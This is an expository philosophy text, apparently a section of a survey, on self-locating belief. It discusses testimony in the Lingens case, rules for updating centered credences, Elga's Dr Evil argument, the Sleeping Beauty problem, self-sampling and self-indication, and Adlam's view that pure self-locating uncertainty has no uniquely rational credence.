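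### Did Bob pass on what he knew?

Philosophers disagree about whether testimony can generate new knowledge or only transmit knowledge that the speaker already has. According to one principle, a hearer can come to know that *p* through a speaker's testimony that *p* only if the speaker knows that *p*. Greco (2015), in "What is Transmission\*?", takes this formulation from Jennifer Lackey, who rejects the principle. To apply the principle to Bob, we have to decide what *p* is.

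| What *p* might be | Does Bob know it? | Is it news to Lingens? |
|---|---|---|
| "I am Rudolf Lingens", as Lingens would mean it | No | Yes |
| That Lingens is Lingens | Yes | No |
| That the person Bob is talking to is Lingens | Yes | Yes |

If transmission means that Lingens ends up in the same state Bob was in, Bob hasn't transmitted any de se knowledge, although he has helped to produce some. If it only means that they share a proposition, a good candidate is the one in the last row of the table, that the person Bob is talking to is Lingens. Bob knows this and Lingens learns it from him, but Lingens has to take the further step to "I am Rudolf Lingens" himself.

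Lackey's best-known example against the principle is a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately. Her pupils come to know things that she doesn't know herself, since she doesn't believe them. Bob's case is different because nothing is wrong with what he believes or why he believes it, and learning more couldn't bring him any closer to knowing "I am Rudolf Lingens."

Some philosophers think that Bob could share Lingens's thought. Longworth (2014), in *You and Me*, suggests that some thoughts about "you" are first-person thoughts directed at another person. Longworth argues that this makes thinking of someone as "you" a way of sharing that person's thought about himself. Verdejo (2026), in *Thoughts about oneself to share in context*, also considers whether anyone else can express the thought you express with "I", in response to a challenge from Bermúdez.

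*Asymmetries between 'you' and 'I'* argues that we can't share first-person thoughts, in any philosophically significant sense, without endangering their connection with reasons for action. In the example of the two hikers, if David shouts "A bear is attacking you!", he might share a thought with John in Longworth's sense, but only John has a reason to curl up. So even if Longworth is right, David doesn't share whatever about John's thought makes him curl up. Similarly, Bob and Lingens might share a thought without Bob being in the state that Lingens needed to be in.

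Greco is interested in a more demanding kind of transmission, in which the hearer doesn't have to do the usual work of finding something out. He thinks it occurs within groups of people who cooperate and need to share information. Such a group has strict standards for accepting new information and looser ones for passing around what it has already checked. A speaker transmits knowledge in this sense if she knows that *p*, the hearer believes it on the basis of her testimony, and both meet the looser standards. A police officer questioning a suspect has to meet the stricter standards, so even if he learns something from the suspect's answer, the suspect hasn't transmitted it in Greco's sense.

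In one of Greco's clearest cases of transmission, a doctor tells her patient that his lab results are negative. The patient is relieved, presumably because he now believes "*My* results are negative". The doctor never believed that about herself. If transmission required the hearer to end up in the same belief state as the speaker, the patient's most important new belief wouldn't count as transmitted. It seems better to say that the doctor transmits an uncentered proposition about the patient and relies on him to apply it to himself.

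It would also be misleading to say that Lingens generated his new knowledge, if that suggests he did all the work. Bob found out who the man at the desk was, and Lingens only had to recognise that Bob was talking to him. Greco allows for this, since he says that transmission can leave the hearer with something to do.

Lingens may not even know exactly what Bob told him. Suppose Bob's words, "You are on floor six", express the proposition that Lingens is on floor six. As far as Lingens can tell, he might be Lauben, in which case they would express a proposition about Lauben. If he had to know which proposition Bob asserted, he couldn't learn from Bob which floor he was on until he knew who he was. Peet argues that testimonial knowledge doesn't require knowledge of what the speaker said, partly because the risk of misunderstanding would otherwise rule out too much of it. That seems right here,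 since Lingens can find his way to the stairs without knowing which proposition Bob expressed, although he does need to be sure that Bob was talking to him.

McMyler (2013) argues in *The epistemic significance of address* that being the addressee also affects who has to justify the belief. If someone challenges what you believe on a speaker's word, you have the right to refer them back to the speaker if the speaker was talking to you, but not if you overheard the remark. So if a guard asks Lingens how he knows that he is Rudolf Lingens, he can say, "Ask Bob." If the guard then asks how he knew that Bob was talking to him, Lingens has to give his own reason, such as "He looked at me and tapped me on the shoulder."

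## How does an agent keep track of its place as time passes?

Suppose Bob tells Lingens, "You are on floor six", and Lingens believes him and walks down to the exit. On the way, Lingens has to stop believing "I am on floor six", even though Bob was right. Beliefs about what time it is go out of date even if the believer doesn't move.

Perry's professor knows all morning that the meeting starts at noon. At 11:30 he is certain that it isn't noon yet, so his credence in "It is noon" is 0. Half an hour later the clock on his wall shows 12:00, and he should now be certain that it is noon. But conditionalization can't get him there. Suppose that at 11:30 he gave a credence of 0.01 to the idea that the clock was broken and already showed 12:00. Then when he looks up:

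new P(noon) = old P(noon and clock shows 12:00) / old P(clock shows 12:00) = 0 / 0.01 = 0

He would conclude that the clock was broken, and miss the meeting. If he had been certain that the clock was accurate, the calculation would be 0/0, which is undefined. Conditionalization rules out possibilities and never restores them, so a credence of 1 in a claim such as "It is not yet noon" can never fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule was meant for claims whose truth value doesn't change, such as that the atomic number of lead is 82.

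Uncertain beliefs can also need to change just because time passes. Meacham's *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010) gives the example of a woman watching an accurate clock who thinks that Mount St. Helens is equally likely to erupt now or a moment from now. Her credence in "Mount St. Helens has erupted" is 1/2. A moment later it should be 1, although she has learned only that the moment has passed.

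A more flexible rule, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, allows for evidence that makes a claim E more likely without making it certain:

new P(H) = old P(H given E) × new P(E) + old P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E)

But if H is "It is noon" and its old credence was 0, both terms on the right are 0 whenever they are defined. Namjoong Kim showed in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule fails just as badly as conditionalization for centered propositions. Lewis had thought that decision theory needed only one change to cover de se beliefs, but he acknowledged in a later footnote that it takes more work.

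### The earlier self as a speaker

Sarah Moss suggested in 2012 that we think of updating as communication from our earlier selves to our present selves. Suppose Ruth hears a forecast on Wednesday morning and gives a credence of 0.8 to "It rains today". She spends the day in a windowless office and learns nothing more about the weather. If she kept this belief unchanged until Thursday, she would then have a credence of 0.8 that it rains on *Thursday*. She would be making the same mistake as Mary, who concludes from John's shout that her own pants are on fire.

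The proposed repairs to conditionalization fall into the same three groups as the repairs for speech, although the comparison isn't exact. John tells Mary one thing, while Ruth wakes up with nearly everything she believed the night before.

### From "today" to "yesterday"

Kim, Meacham and Wolfgang Schwarz have all proposed rules that shift the center. On Thursday, Ruth's credence in "It rained yesterday" should be what her credence in "It rains today" was on Wednesday, which is 0.8. Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world*, describes this as moving the center of each possibility forward to the next point where information arrives, and then conditionalizing as usual. In Meacham's version, your "successor" is normally you at that next point, and the rule is:

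new P(A) = old P(A will be true of my successor, given that E will be true of my successor)

This explains how the professor gets to his meeting. If the clock shows 12:00 when he next looks at it, his new credence in "It is noon" equals his old credence that it would be noon the next time he looked, given that the clock would then show 12:00. That old credence was 1, so he is now certain that it is noon.

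The rule also covers some people who lose track of time. Suppose you look away from the clock knowing what you will see next, but you think it's 50% likely that you will see it at one o'clock. When you see it, your credence that it is one o'clock should be 50%.

It might seem more natural to start from the later time, by asking yourself how long it feels since you last checked and shifting your old beliefs by that much. *Belief update*, a blog post by Schwarz, gives a case where this goes wrong. Doctors are about to put you into a coma. You are 90% confident that they will wake you after a week and 10% confident that they will wake you after a day. You also know that when you wake up it will feel as if hardly any time has passed, however long it has been. Suppose this feeling gives a probability of 0.9 to one day having passed and 0.01 to a week. If you shift your beliefs by the feeling,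 you get:

a week has passed: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

a day has passed: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Given that you have only just woken up, only these two possibilities remain, and the second is ten times as likely as the first, so you would be about 91% confident that you had slept for a day. But you expected this feeling either way, so it shouldn't have changed your confidence. Schwarz concludes that your earlier opinion about how much time would pass should determine the shift. Your sense of time then counts as one more piece of evidence, like a glance at a clock.

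Shifting can give inconsistent credences when an agent may have more than one successor. In Meacham's simplest case, you know that you are about to split into two people whose surroundings look the same. You are certain that one of your successors will be the first person and that one will be the second. After the split, the rule therefore assigns credence 1 to both "I am the first" and "I am the second", which can't both be true.

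Meacham considers two ways of scaling these numbers down. The local version keeps the total for each possible world fixed and divides it among the people you might be in that world. The global version scales all the possibilities together. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you split. If it lands heads, you stay whole and wake up in room 1. If it lands tails, you split, and the first copy wakes up in room 1 and the second in room 2. The rooms look alike, and somebody tells you your room number a little later.

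| | Heads | Tails, first copy | Tails, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, on waking | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Local, after hearing "room 1" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Global, on waking | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Global, after hearing "room 1" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Meacham prefers the local version. On the global version, your credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when you wake up, even if the scientists told you beforehand exactly what you would experience. This case is related to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Both versions also depend on who counts as your successor, and Meacham leaves open whether personal identity or psychological progression should decide that.

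### Remembering the date

Under the uncentered rules, Ruth remembers something that doesn't go out of date. Joseph Halpern, Moss, and Meacham (in an earlier paper) all proposed such rules. On Wednesday Ruth knows the date, so she also has a credence of 0.8 in "It rains on Wednesday", which she can keep on Thursday. If she then sees the date on a newspaper, she can work out that it probably rained yesterday.

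Schwarz describes the usual procedure in his blog posts on self-location. First, you conditionalize on the uncentered part of your evidence, which rules out every world where nobody ever has that evidence. Then, in each remaining world, you place yourself at the one point where someone has it.

There may be more than one such point. Suppose Ruth was exhausted and might have slept through Thursday. If Thursday morning and Friday morning would look the same to her, the procedure doesn't settle which morning she should think it is. She still has a credence of 0.8 that it rained on Wednesday, but she doesn't know whether Wednesday was yesterday. On a shifting rule, she could use her bedtime opinion about how long she would probably sleep.

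An agent may also never have known the date. If Ruth gets soaked on Wednesday but thinks it may be Tuesday, she is certain that it is raining *today* but unsure whether it rains on Wednesday. If she keeps only her belief about Wednesday, she loses most of what she knew. In Stalnaker's and Moss's accounts, she can remember that it rained on *that* day, whichever day of the week it was, but she still has to recognise that day as yesterday.

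Copying causes a different problem, which Meacham raises against his own earlier rule. Imagine that scientists toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they leave you whole and toss a second coin to decide whether you wake up in a black room or a white one. If it lands tails, they split you and put one copy in each room. Your uncentered beliefs before waking are:

heads and black: 1/4; heads and white: 1/4; tails: 1/2

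Now you wake up and see black walls. The uncentered part of what you learn is that someone in your situation sees black walls. This rules out only "heads and white", so your credence in heads becomes (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. If the walls had been white, it would also be 1/3. So you could have predicted that you would lose confidence in heads whatever you saw, which is a strange way to respond to evidence. The local shifting rule avoids this by dividing your 1/2 credence in tails equally between the copies. Seeing black then leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

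### Keeping only what can't have changed

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, keeps conditionalization but lets an agent use it between two times only if, at the later time, she is still certain of everything she was certain of at the earlier one. To meet this condition, we replace claims such as "It is now afternoon" with claims whose truth value doesn't change.

In his example, Olga wakes up and sees her clock blinking "6 a.m.", so it must have reset during the night. She is certain that it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again the clock blinks "2 p.m." How confident should she be that it is now afternoon? She can't conditionalize on "The clock now reads 2 p.m.", because when she first woke, she was certain that this was false. But as she fell back asleep, she could have asked herself how likely it was that her *second*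 awakening would be in the afternoon if the clock then read 2 p.m. That likelihood should be her credence now, because she is certain that this is her second awakening.

In Ruth's case, Titelbaum's rule gives the same result as the uncentered rules, because she can replace "today" with "Wednesday" on the day itself and "yesterday" with "Wednesday" a day later. But his rule doesn't exclude every self-locating belief. Suppose Ruth isn't sure at breakfast whether it is Wednesday or Thursday. She knows it will still be the same day at lunch, so she can carry her credence in "Today is Wednesday" over from breakfast to lunch unchanged.

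The method requires a description that the agent is certain picks out the present. If Olga might have woken up a third time and forgotten it, she can no longer replace "now" with "my second awakening". Titelbaum acknowledges that the method needs an addition for such cases. The same problem arises if someone may have copied Olga, since "Olga's second awakening" might then describe two people's awakenings.

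### Does a memory have to be interpreted?

Moss's comparison suggests that Ruth has to work out how she is related to the person whose beliefs she remembers. Schwarz thinks memory differs from speech in this respect. Mary had to know how she was related to John before she could use what he told her. But on his view, updating is just how one agent's beliefs should develop from each moment to the next, so Ruth needs no separate evidence that the earlier beliefs were her own.

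Schwarz has shown that, under the usual idealizations, the rule he and Meacham arrived at gives the best expected accuracy. It also protects an agent who follows it from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look fair one at a time but together guarantee a loss. Yet in *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone. He thinks this is because most philosophers don't believe that past beliefs constrain present ones. In their view, you should believe what your present evidence supports, and your past beliefs matter only if you now have evidence of what they were.

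In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If you go by the sea, the guardians at the gate replace your memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains. You go by the mountains, so on the road you are certain that the coin landed heads. Arntzenius thinks your credence in heads should go back to 1/2 once you are through the gate, because you would remember the mountains either way. But by conditionalization it should stay at 1, since nobody has tampered with your memory and you have learned nothing that counts against heads.

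Meacham offers a compromise for people who don't know what they used to believe. They should take each earlier state they might have been in, work out what their updating rule would recommend from there, and average the results according to how likely they think each state is. In Shangri La this gives:

P(heads) = P(I used to be certain of heads) × 1 + P(I used to be certain of tails) × 0

But you used to be certain of heads if and only if the coin landed heads, so the two sides are equal whatever your credence is now. To get 1/2, you need a further principle, such as that your credence should match the known chances of a fair coin.

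Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues for keeping beliefs that your earlier evidence supported, even if your later evidence no longer does. In his example, you have good reason on Monday to think you aren't a brain in a vat. By Friday, there is such a brain, in the same state as yours. He thinks you should still believe that you aren't that brain. One of his reasons is that otherwise you could make yourself more confident of something pleasant that you can't bring about, just by tampering with your own evidence.

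This is persuasive for an agent whose beliefs really have continued without a break. But the traveller who came by sea has the same memories and would feel just as entitled to be certain. A rule that people can check they are following can't treat the two travellers differently.

### A note that reads "You are in room 3"

An agent reading its own records is in much the same position as someone listening to another speaker. Suppose the warehouse robot finds the line "You are in room 3" in its log. To use this, it has to assume that the note is about itself, just as Lingens assumed that Bob was talking about him, and that nobody has moved it since it wrote the note. A second line, "Nobody has moved you since the last note", would not be enough, because someone could have moved the robot after it wrote that line.

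The robot could have written "Robot 17 was in room 3 at 18:00 on 4 March". That sentence stays true wherever the robot goes and whoever reads it. But the robot can't use the sentence to work out where it is now unless it knows that it is Robot 17, how long ago 18:00 on 4 March was, and whether it has moved since.

Now suppose that technicians have copied the whole log into an identical robot in room 5, and both robots know this. Each finds the note, so neither can learn anything from finding it. If a robot's credence that it is in room 3 was *c* before it read the note, then afterwards it is:

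(*c* × 1) / 1 = *c*

Looking around won't help an agent tell which room it is in if the rooms are alike. Schwarz points out that light-sensitive cells in the eye respond to the light that reaches them, not to where or when it reaches them, and the same is true of a camera.

A sign reading "Room 3" painted on the wall would help, as the red door would have helped the two amnesiacs, because copying the log does not copy the wall. A photograph of the sign stored in the robot's log would not help, since the robot in room 5 would have the same photograph.

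## How should you divide your belief among the observers you might be?

Finding the note didn't change either warehouse robot's credence that it was in room 3, but it's still unclear what that credence should have been beforehand. One half seems natural, since there are two robots. But a complete description of the warehouse would list both robots and both rooms, and would be the same whichever robot read it.

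### Adding an observer to the physics

Cosmologists have this problem on a larger scale. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) consider a universe so big that everything we know, including every record of every experiment, probably has an exact duplicate elsewhere. A physical theory gives what they call third-person predictions, such as how many copies of our data the universe is likely to contain. To test the theory, we need first-person predictions about what *we* will observe next. A third-person theory doesn't give these by itself, because it "has no notion of 'we' or 'us'" (*The Observer Strikes Back*, 2015) and different copies may observe different things.

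Srednicki and Hartle therefore add a *xerographic distribution* ξ, which gives, for each copy of our data, the probability that we are that copy. With N copies, the obvious choice is 1/N for each, but they treat this as an assumption that could be wrong. In their view, observations test a theory T and ξ together.

They illustrate this with a model universe that goes through a series of cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles, and each has a 1/2 chance of containing an observer. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only 20 are. You look around and see red. How strongly this supports the all-red theory depends on how you think of your own place in the universe:

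- If you use only the fact that *someone* sees red, you learn almost nothing. The probability of this is 1 − (1/2)^100 on the all-red theory and 1 − (1/2)^20 on the other, and both are above 0.999999.
- If you are equally likely to be any observer in the universe, your chance of seeing red is 1 on the all-red theory and 20/100 on the other. If you started out undecided, you should now have a credence of 5/6 in the all-red theory.
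- If you are equally likely to be any of the observers *who see red*, you were bound to see red on either theory, so you again learn almost nothing.

Srednicki and Hartle hope that scientists can test different distributions against each other, as they do with theories. Chen's *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that the evidence will always favor one. Physicists usually explain why ice melts in hot coffee and never forms there by supposing that the universe began in a very orderly state. But in a universe that lasts long enough, random fluctuations will also produce copies of us, including "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance with false memories. So the usual explanation needs an extra assumption, that we live fairly soon after the Big Bang. Chen shows that someone who thinks all the order around us is a random fluctuation can add an equally convenient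 assumption about where we are. With these assumptions added, the two explanations fit our evidence equally well but disagree about almost the entire past.

### A letter that takes away what you knew

If evidence can't settle how to divide your belief, perhaps a principle of rationality can. Adam Elga proposed one in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his example, Dr Evil is in his battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr Evil's, so Dup is reading the same letter. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

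Elga argues that Dr Evil should now be equally confident that he is Dr Evil and that he is Dup, and should surrender.

If this is right, testimony can take self-location away. Dr Evil knew who he was until he read the letter, and the letter contains only truths about the world. When Bob told Lingens who he was, he ruled out possibilities until only one was left. This letter does the reverse:

before: {(*w*, Evil)}

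after: {(*v*, Evil), (*v*, Dup)}

Here *v* is a world with a duplicate in it, which Dr Evil had not taken seriously before. The Force begins its letter "Dear Sir" and apologises for not addressing him by name. If the letter had begun "Dear Dr Evil", Dup's copy would have been misleading. The Force would also find it hard to undo the damage, because any later message that reaches both men word for word will leave them as uncertain as they were.

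Dr Evil might object that he remembers growing up as Dr Evil and ought to trust his memories. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember waking before, but he can't conclude that it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember it at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr Evil can trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr Evil, but he can't be sure that it happened to *him*.

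Someone who agrees with Schwarz that you may keep beliefs your earlier evidence supported will resist this. Conditionalization would also keep Dr Evil certain of who he is. But Dup would feel just as entitled to his certainty, as would the traveller who reached Shangri La by sea.

### Why exactly half?

Elga's principle is that *similar centered worlds deserve equal credence*. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers can't tell their situations apart. Without the first condition, you would have to give equal credence to the actual world, centered on you, and some other possible world, centered on a brain in a vat with your experiences. Elga calls that absurd. But the principle does apply to brains in your own world. Suppose a maintenance man is dusting a row of brains in vats and notices that their program is labeled "maintenance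 man dusts brains in vats". If there are many of these brains and they share his experiences, Elga's principle implies that he should be confident he is one of them.

To defend the principle, Elga adds a coin toss. After Al falls asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When Al wakes up, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), and likewise TA and TD for tails. Elga makes three claims about what his credences should be:

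1. His credence in heads is 0.1.
2. His credence in heads *given that he is Al* is also 0.1, because the toss has nothing to do with the duplication.
3. His credence in heads *given that either HA or TD is true* is 0.1 as well.

From claims 2 and 3 it follows that

P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TA)) = P(HA) / (P(HA) + P(TD))

so P(TA) = P(TD). Tails has a credence of 0.9 in total, which makes each of these 0.45. Claim 2 then makes P(HA) 0.05, and that leaves 0.05 for HD. So Al's credence that he is Al is 0.05 + 0.45 = 1/2.

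Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a variation in which the researchers put one of the two into a coma. If the coin lands heads, only Al wakes up, and if tails, only the duplicate does. Whoever wakes up knows that either HA or TD is true. Elga thinks this person's credence in heads should still be 0.1, because someone was going to wake up with these experiences either way. If Al could trust his memories of being Al, he could wake up and announce "I made it!", but the duplicate would announce the same thing.

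This is a good reply to someone who thinks Al should be certain that he is Al. It is weaker against someone who thinks Al's memories give him only slightly more reason to believe that he is Al than that he is the duplicate. In the coma case, that person will put the probability of heads slightly above 0.1. Insisting on exactly 0.1 assumes that Al should treat the two identities alike, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

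Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that indifference principles normally treat uncertainty as if it were risk. When you know a coin is fair, you know the odds, and a credence of 1/2 reflects them. Dr Evil knows of no odds that he is Dup, so it's unclear why he should have any exact credence that he is.

Elga himself is uneasy about another strange consequence, that the fate of the Earth could depend on which side had more brains in vats. Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with brains in vats that share his experiences, each of which would suffer if it surrendered. With 300 of them, his credence that he is Dup would be only 1/302. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil could continue this "brain race" with millions.

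### Sleeping Beauty

Uncertainty about where you are can also affect what you believe about the rest of the world. The standard example comes from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, and the wakings all feel the same. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

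"Thirders" answer 1/3, and "halfers" answer 1/2. Elga is a thirder. His argument compares the three situations she might be in:

1. If someone told her that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor either day. So tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday should have equal credence.
2. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Then if someone told her that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday should have equal credence.
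3. All three situations are therefore equally likely, and heads is true in only one of them.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has since learned nothing that bears on the coin. Her credence in tails is then also 1/2, split into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday. If someone tells her that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday awakening, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

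Some philosophers, known as double halfers, think it should be 1/2 both before and after she hears this.

| Credence in heads | Thirder | Lewis | Double halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After hearing "It's Monday" | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| After hearing "It's Tuesday" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns match the results of Meacham's global and local rules for people who may have split in two. On both views, hearing that it is Monday makes Beauty more confident that the coin landed heads, even though the message is about where she is in time.

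Each answer has an awkward consequence. If Beauty follows Lewis, then on hearing that it is Monday she is 2/3 confident that a fair coin to be tossed that night will land heads. Lewis accepted this because he thought the announcement gives her unusual evidence about the future. If she follows the thirders, she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 the next day, although she will have no new information about the world and her mind will be working perfectly. Ordinarily, if you know that you will rationally come to hold an opinion without learning anything, you should hold it already. Elga accepts that Beauty is an exception. In his view, her location in time has become relevant by Monday to how the coin lands.

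Double halfers avoid both of these problems. They can say that only the uncentered part of a message bears on the coin. "Someone tells Beauty that it is Monday" is true whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. "Someone tells Beauty that it is Tuesday" is true only if the coin lands tails, so it lowers her credence in heads to 0. By the ordinary rules of probability, her credence on waking should be an average of these two values, which is less than 1/2 unless she is already certain that it is Monday. Double halfers therefore have to restrict conditionalization or explain why it doesn't apply. Bostrom (2007) takes the second course in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, arguing that his "hybrid" model only appears to violate conditionalization.

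Dorr (2008), in *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, gives a short argument against all halfers that doesn't assume the two days are equally likely given tails. On Monday, Beauty's credence in heads *given that it is Monday* should match her credence on Sunday, which was 1/2. Her credence in heads given that it isn't Monday is about 0. So if *m* is her credence that it is Monday:

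P(heads) = *m* × 1/2 + (1 − *m*) × 0 = *m*/2

Since she isn't sure what day it is, *m* is less than 1 and her credence in heads is less than 1/2. Lewis would reject the first step, because he thinks her credence in heads given that it is Monday should be 2/3.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports 1/3 by bringing in an outsider, Prince Probability, who comes across Beauty while she is awake. Suppose he visits on Monday or Tuesday at random. If the coin landed heads, he had a 1/2 chance of finding her awake, and if it landed tails, he was certain to. So his credence in heads should be:

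(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

Elga's method also agrees with the outsider's when the coin is unfair or there are many wakings, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* counts this agreement in favor of Elga's method. A halfer can reply that the prince learned something by finding Beauty awake, because he might have found her asleep, whereas she could never have found herself asleep. But then she and the prince would disagree about the coin while sitting in the same room, even after telling each other all this.

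### Counting observers

Two general rules produce the same numbers. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, state them roughly as follows:

- The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your *reference class*, which is the group of observers you count yourself among.
- The *self-indication assumption* is that your own existence gives you reason to favor hypotheses on which there are more observers. In its usual form, you multiply your credence in each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies.

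The first rule doesn't require that anything picked you at random, as Bostrom and Ćirković point out. According to *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017), this kind of assumption amounts to a uniform xerographic distribution over the reference class, which treats you as equally likely to be any observer in it.

To apply the rules to Beauty, we can count each of her wakings as an observer. With self-sampling alone, heads and tails keep their credences of 1/2, and tails divides its share between two wakings. This gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is Lewis's answer. If we add self-indication, we first multiply heads by 1 and tails by 2:

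heads : tails = 1/2 × 1 : 1/2 × 2 = 1 : 2

Heads now gets a credence of 1/3, as does each tails waking. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) likewise associates self-sampling with halfer conclusions and self-indication with thirder ones.

Lewis's answer depends on leaving everyone else out of the reference class. If Beauty adds 98 wakings of people unconnected to the experiment to the class, then 1 waking in 99 is hers if the coin landed heads, and 2 in 100 are hers if it landed tails. She is therefore almost twice as likely to find that she is Beauty if it landed tails, so self-sampling puts her credence in heads at about 0.336, even though the coin and the experiment haven't changed.

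The best-known objection to self-sampling is that it leads to the *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed. If we number all humans in order of birth, you are roughly the 70 billionth. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.1 that there will be 200 billion humans in total and 0.9 that there will be 200 trillion. If you are a random sample from all of them, your chance of having exactly your birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. So the odds become:

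0.1 / (200 billion) : 0.9 / (200 trillion) = 100 : 0.9

Just thinking about when you were born has raised your credence in the smaller total from 10% to about 99%. Lewis's Beauty reasons the same way when she hears that it is Monday. In both cases, an early position is more likely if the series is short.

Self-indication cancels this shift exactly. It first multiplies the two hypotheses by 200 billion and 200 trillion, so after you take account of your birth rank you are back at 0.1 and 0.9. But it causes trouble when you don't know your position. Bostrom and Ćirković imagine physicists with two equally good theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the two. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the second theory is a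 trillion times more likely to be true:

(1/2 × 10^36) / (1/2 × 10^24) = 10^12

The physicist Ken Olum defended self-indication and accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally likely. He suggested that they might not, because we should think a theory less likely the bigger the universe it proposes. Bostrom and Ćirković responded with two theories that propose universes of the same size, one with a trillion times as many observers as the other. This time the physicists do the experiment, which has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, and it favors the theory with fewer observers. The philosopher started with odds of a trillion to one against that theory, so he still thinks the odds are about a million to one against it, and he bets that repeating the experiment will favor the other theory.

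This seems a more serious problem than the doomsday argument, since the philosopher keeps ignoring a nearly perfect experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković reject both conclusions. They keep a form of self-sampling but let the reference class depend partly on what you know at the time, and so find the doomsday argument inconclusive. But people can then choose different reference classes and get different answers.

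### Does any answer have to be right?

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) thinks this search for the correct credences is a mistake. She distinguishes two kinds of self-locating uncertainty. Suppose you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is. In each possible world you woke at only one time that morning, so you are really wondering which world is actual. Someone else could wonder the same thing about you, and facts about how long people sleep can guide you both. Adlam calls this *superficially* self-locating uncertainty. The uncertainty is *pure* when the possibilities all belong to the same world, as they do for Dr Evil. An outsider who knows all about Dr Evil and Dup has no corresponding uncertainty.

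A small difference between two copies can turn pure uncertainty into the superficial kind. In Adlam's example, scientists make two copies of a woman and dye one copy's hair blue and the other's green. If the copies feel exactly the same when they wake up, and the scientists decided in advance which body would get which color, each copy's uncertainty about her hair is pure. But if one of the dyes stings the eyes, the copy with sore eyes can ask what color hair *the copy with sore eyes* has, and a chemist who had never met her could help answer that.

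Adlam argues that in pure cases, rationality requires only that your credences obey the laws of probability. The main argument is that when indifference works elsewhere, it works because of the process that produced the outcome. Suppose someone drops a needle on a wooden floor, and you want to know how likely it is to cross a crack between the boards. You get one answer if you treat all angles as equally likely, and another if you do this for the vertical distance between the needle's ends. The first is usually better, because people tend to drop needles without aiming. The process therefore makes one way of dividing up the possibilities better than another. In the Dr Evil case, a process made Dup, so that there were then two men, but no process placed "you" in one or the other.

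Adlam also considers whether bets could settle the matter. If all the copies have to bet the same way, the best odds depend on whose winnings count. You might decide that Boltzmann brains don't matter, since they won't last long enough to spend their winnings, and then you should always bet that you aren't one. The odds follow from how much you decide each copy matters, so a credence based on them only reflects what you care about.

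This also gives Adlam an answer to Elga's coma argument. In the coma case, whoever wakes up is either Al in a heads world or the duplicate in a tails world. These are different worlds, so the uncertainty is superficial and the coin's chances can guide the person's credences. In the original case, both men wake up whichever way the coin lands, and Adlam sees no reason to use the same credences there.

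If Adlam is right, you can accept that most observers with your experiences are simulations without having to believe that you are probably one. The presumptuous philosopher would be wrong no matter how he calculated the probabilities. Adlam mostly sets aside cases like Beauty's, which mix the two kinds of uncertainty, but suggests that the double halfers are right about her.

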